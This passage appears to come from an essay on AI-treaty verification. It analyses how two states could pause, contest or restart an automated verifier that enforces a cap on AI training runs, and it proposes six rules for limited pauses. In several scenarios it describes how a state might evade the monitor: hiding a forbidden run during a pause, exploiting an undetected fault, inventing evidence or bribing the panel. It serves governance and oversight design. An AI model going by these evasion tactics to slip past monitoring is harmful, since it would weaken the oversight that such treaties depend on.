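This arithmetic is unreliable even for machines, because one cause can disable several devices at once. *Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand*, a 2015 paper on modelling safety systems, therefore adds a factor for shared causes to each type of failure. In *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures*, a 2022 study of the systems that shut down nuclear reactors, shared hardware faults were the main concern.

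States can fail together for more reasons than machines can. If State C always votes with State A, the two win every vote under a two-of-three rule, as if A decided alone. The chance of an abusive stop then rises from 0.7% to 5%, and the chance of a blocked stop from 10.4% to 20%.

But A and B will often want opposite things. Suppose the verifier's faults hurt A half the time and B the other half. The state hurt by a fault never refuses a stop, and its rival refuses 40% of the time, so each still refuses 20% of the time on average. The either-state rule now never blocks a needed stop, while the both-states rule blocks 40% of them. A state that benefits from its rival's troubles may refuse even more often than 40% of the time.

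In a crisis, A and B may both want to stop the verifier at the same time. If every abusive stop came from a crisis that affected them equally, the both-states rule would allow an abusive stop in 5% of years instead of 0.25%. States that rely on the cap but have no vote would then lose the verifier, and neither A nor B would object.

The percentages also depend on the rule itself. A relay fails at the same rate however many relays the system needs, but a government responds to incentives. If A can stop the verifier alone, it can use that power to threaten B, so the 5% will probably rise. If A needs B's consent, B can demand something in return, so the 20% will probably rise.

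### Two states have no middle threshold

With two voters, there are only four possible rules: A decides alone, B decides alone, either can decide, or both must agree. Weighting the votes doesn't add a fifth. If A has two votes and B has one, a threshold of two lets A decide alone, and a threshold of three requires both.

Tossing a coin to choose between the either-state and both-states rules doesn't help much, because the chances of an abusive stop and of a blocked one are the same as when one state decides alone. The chance of an abusive stop would be 5%, halfway between 9.75% and 0.25%, and the chance of a blocked one would be 20%, halfway between 4% and 36%. The coin toss would, however, prevent the same state from always deciding.

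Proposals for AI treaties often give each of the main powers a veto. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, any training run of more than 10^22 operations needs written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors on site. Because either side can withhold approval, this arrangement works well for stopping dangerous runs but also lets each side block harmless ones.

A and B could add other states as voters, but these would have to be independent of both, and there may not be many because A and B would control so much trade and military protection. Aarne and Petrie add that a larger group takes longer to agree on rule changes, and that if everyone must sign, the most risk-tolerant member decides how strict the rules can be.

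Control Engineering also suggests another solution for a plant with only two devices, which is to add diagnostics that detect a faulty device. A treaty could similarly test a state's reasons for a stop instead of counting more votes. It could also limit the effect of a stop by a single state.

### Six rules for a limited stop

A and B could combine the following rules:

1. Either state may pause the verifier for seven days without giving a reason, at most twice in any twelve months.
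2. The verifier restarts automatically at the end of the pause unless both states object.
3. A state that wants a longer suspension, of up to 30 days in total, must show evidence to a panel of engineers that both states chose in advance. Unless the panel accepts the evidence, the verifier restarts on time.
4. All meters keep recording under seal, and the verifier checks the stored readings when it restarts.
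5. A fallback monitor, made up of human inspectors and a simpler computer program, takes over during the pause.
6. The cap stays in force, but neither state has to act on a disputed finding until the pause ends.

Under these rules, a pause stops the machine in State C from reading data and issuing findings. It doesn't give State A the right to touch its own meters.

Keeping the pause short greatly reduces the verification time lost to abuse. If either state could stop the verifier indefinitely and each stop lasted a year, a 9.75% yearly chance of a stop would mean losing about 36 days of verification a year on average. With seven-day pauses at the same rate, the average loss would be less than one day a year. States would probably use short pauses more often, but even if A and B both used every pause allowed, the verifier would be off for only 28 days a year.

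A state could abuse the right to pause by taking several pauses in a row. If the limit applied to each calendar year, A could take two pauses at the end of December and two more at the start of January, for a total of 28 consecutive days. Applying the limit to any twelve-month period keeps A to 14 days. B could add another 14, but it would have little reason to help A hide a training run.

A fixed seven-day pause may also become too long. Seven days is 7% of a 100-day training run but half of a two-week one. The treaty could instead limit the pause to a tenth of the shortest forbidden run. If that run shrank to two weeks, the pause would fall to little more than a day, which is too short for most repairs. To prevent this, the states would also have to limit the growth in their chips.

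### Restarting by default

Because the verifier restarts automatically, a state that wants it to stay off needs the other state's consent. The snapback of UN sanctions on Iran reversed the default in a similar way.

Scher and colleagues use a similar default for changes to their draft treaty's technical limits. The head of the technical body can change a limit immediately if waiting would be a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it, and every council member, including the United States and China, has a veto. The draft also lets the technical body pause a worrying training run until it considers the run safe, with no time limit. As written, the council members' veto over the body's decisions seems to cover these pauses too, so A might be able to cancel an order to pause its own run.

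A timer in the machine should restart it, so that no official has to announce the restart. But if the machine is dangerous because an intruder controls it, A and B would have to object jointly within seven days to keep it off. If B refused, A could lawfully keep it off only through the panel.

### Evidence, sealed data and a fallback

Requiring evidence for a long suspension makes it harder for A to invent a complaint, but the treaty has to say what evidence counts. Finke describes a similar difficulty in relaxing a cap on AI training, where the conditions that are easiest to verify tend to be less accurate measures of the real risk. If the treaty allowed a long suspension only when the panel had found a forged signature, the condition would be easy to confirm but would leave out many serious faults. A broader condition, such as "the verifier is unreliable", would cover them all, but the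 panel could argue for months about whether it had been met.

The panel also can't punish a state that ignores it. Finke expects reputation to be a great power's main reason to comply with an AI agreement if its rivals can't switch off its chips. A state that has just lost a technical argument in public may care about its reputation, but one preparing for war may not.

If data are stored under seal during a pause, the verifier gets them late instead of losing them. If A starts a forbidden run on the first day of the pause, the verifier will find it in the stored readings a week later, with 93 days of the run left. But this fails if A holds the only copy or the only key, as Iran did with its camera recordings, and it doesn't help if a meter was recording incorrectly.

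The fallback is useful only if it doesn't share the verifier's fault. A simpler program that reads the same power meters would repeat any errors in their readings. Inspectors who count chips and check which machines are running would make different mistakes, but they can't tell what a chip is computing, and they would need regular practice.

If the fallback inspectors reveal less than the verifier, A may be tempted to make the temporary arrangement permanent by raising one complaint after another. The 30-day limit is therefore as important as the fallback.

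Keeping the cap in force makes clear that a pause doesn't permit a larger training run, but B must still rely mostly on A's promise. Informal promises are easy to lose track of. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months after the treaty expired, though an American official said he knew of no informal understanding. A and B should put the promise in their treaty and let the pausing state use the sealed data to prove afterwards that it kept its word.

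### A faulty verifier

In the earlier false alarm, the verifier mistook A's new cooling system for training, and A had to idle a tenth of its chips. Under a both-states rule, B could block a pause in such a case. Under an either-state rule with no time limit, A could stop the verifier at once, but B couldn't be sure that it would ever restart.

Under the six rules, A pauses the verifier and keeps its chips running under the cap. Its engineers then run a simple test for the panel. They switch off the chips, leave the cooling on and run a copy of the verifier on the new readings. If the copy still reports training, the verifier is clearly faulty. The panel then extends the suspension, engineers correct the program, and the verifier rechecks the stored readings and issues a new finding.

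An intermittent fault would be harder to handle. If the false alarm appears once every few months and the engineers can't reproduce it, the panel can't confirm the fault, and the verifier restarts with it still there. A could use its second pause, but after that it would have to accept the findings or break the treaty. The treaty could require inspectors to confirm any finding before a penalty takes effect. This would protect A from false alarms but delay the response to a real breach.

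The rules don't help with a fault that benefits the only state that knows about it. Suppose the verifier fails to count training on one type of chip, and State A discovers this by accident. A has no reason to pause anything, and State B doesn't know that it should. *Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand* distinguishes failures that a system detects while running from those that only periodic tests reveal and those that appear only when someone needs the system. To find hidden failures earlier, State C's engineers could regularly feed the verifier false records that contain a known violation. These tests would reveal only failures to detect the kinds of violation that the engineers thought to include.

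### Suspected spying

Now suppose that A's engineers open a power meter and find a radio transmitter that shouldn't be there.

Pausing the machine in State C isn't enough, because the transmitter is in A, and the rule that all meters keep recording would require A to leave it running. The treaty therefore needs an exception that lets A replace a suspect meter. Staff from both states could remove it together, seal it in a bag for the panel and install a spare that both had tested. Readings would stop for an hour or two.

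The panel could probably confirm within a week that the transmitter exists, but not who put it there. B might have planted it to spy on A, or A might have planted it to get a suspension. Replacing the meter works in either case, so the rules shouldn't require the panel to decide who is guilty first. A could still pursue its complaint against B while the verifier ran.

Secret evidence is a much bigger problem. If A learns about the spying from an agent inside B's government, it can't show the panel how it knows without endangering the agent. The verifier will restart after seven days, and A must then either accept a possible leak or stop supplying its records. A state that believed its military secrets were leaking would probably stop supplying them. A has those seven days to look for physical evidence it can share, such as unexplained network traffic, but that may not be enough.

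The fallback could make this dispute worse. A state that fears spying may object to human inspectors even more than to a machine, because people can look around and talk to staff. A and B could agree on a less intrusive fallback for spying complaints, such as cameras that show only whether a building's cooling fans are running. B would then learn less during the pause, and A would have a reason to call every complaint a spying complaint.

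### A threat before a negotiation

Finally, suppose A and B have trade talks on 20 June, and the next monthly finding is due on 15 June. On 1 June, A warns that it will stop the verifier unless B lowers its tariffs.

If either state could stop the verifier indefinitely, B would have to take A's threat to stop it seriously. B might not see another finding for years, which would give A more time to train a forbidden model. A rule requiring both states to agree to a stop would remove A's threat, but B could make the same kind of threat the next time A needed B's consent to a repair.

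The six rules leave A with a weak threat. A could pause the verifier on 14 June and delay the finding until the day after the talks. Its second pause would keep the verifier off until 28 June. The verifier would then restart, check the stored readings and issue the finding. A would have no pauses left until the following June. B could reasonably refuse to lower its tariffs in exchange for a finding that it would get two weeks later anyway.

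A could still gain from the timing of a pause. If B suspected a breach and wanted the June finding before the talks, even a short delay would hurt B. The treaty could prevent this by letting a pause begin only after the next finding, but A would then have to accept that finding even if it believed an intruder had forged it. A better compromise might be to let B send inspectors within two days of any pause that delays a finding.

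A might also invent evidence. If it fooled the panel, it could keep the verifier off for 30 days in total, although the meters would still be recording. The panel's members would be obvious targets for bribery and threats, so A and B would need to replace them regularly and keep their identities secret until a dispute began.

### When the host state refuses

All of these rules depend on A keeping its meters running and letting the machine read them. A can refuse, and an automatic restart in State C can't reconnect a meter in A.

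A refusal can last a long time. Hürriyet Daily News quotes the IAEA as still asking Iran for "incremental steps" towards inspections seventeen months after the first attacks, and Iran decides whether to take each step.

The six rules would give B an earlier warning, but how useful the warning is depends on what B may do next. Suppose A pauses the verifier on 1 March, starts a forbidden 100-day run the same day and refuses to reconnect its meters on 8 March. A will finish on 9 June. If the treaty releases B from the cap as soon as A refuses, and B already has the chips and data it needs, B can start on 8 March and finish on 16 June, a week after A. If B must instead wait the Vienna Convention's usual three months, it can't start until 8 June and will finish on 16 September, more than three months after A.

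Releasing B immediately would also be risky, because a fire or a broken cable could stop A's meters from reconnecting, and B might then start a forbidden run in response to an accident. The treaty could give A 48 hours to let inspectors into the data centre and release B only if A kept them out. This would delay B by two days if A were cheating, and would let an honest A prove that it was not. But releasing B from the cap would do little good if B had no spare chips and needed a year to build a data centre.
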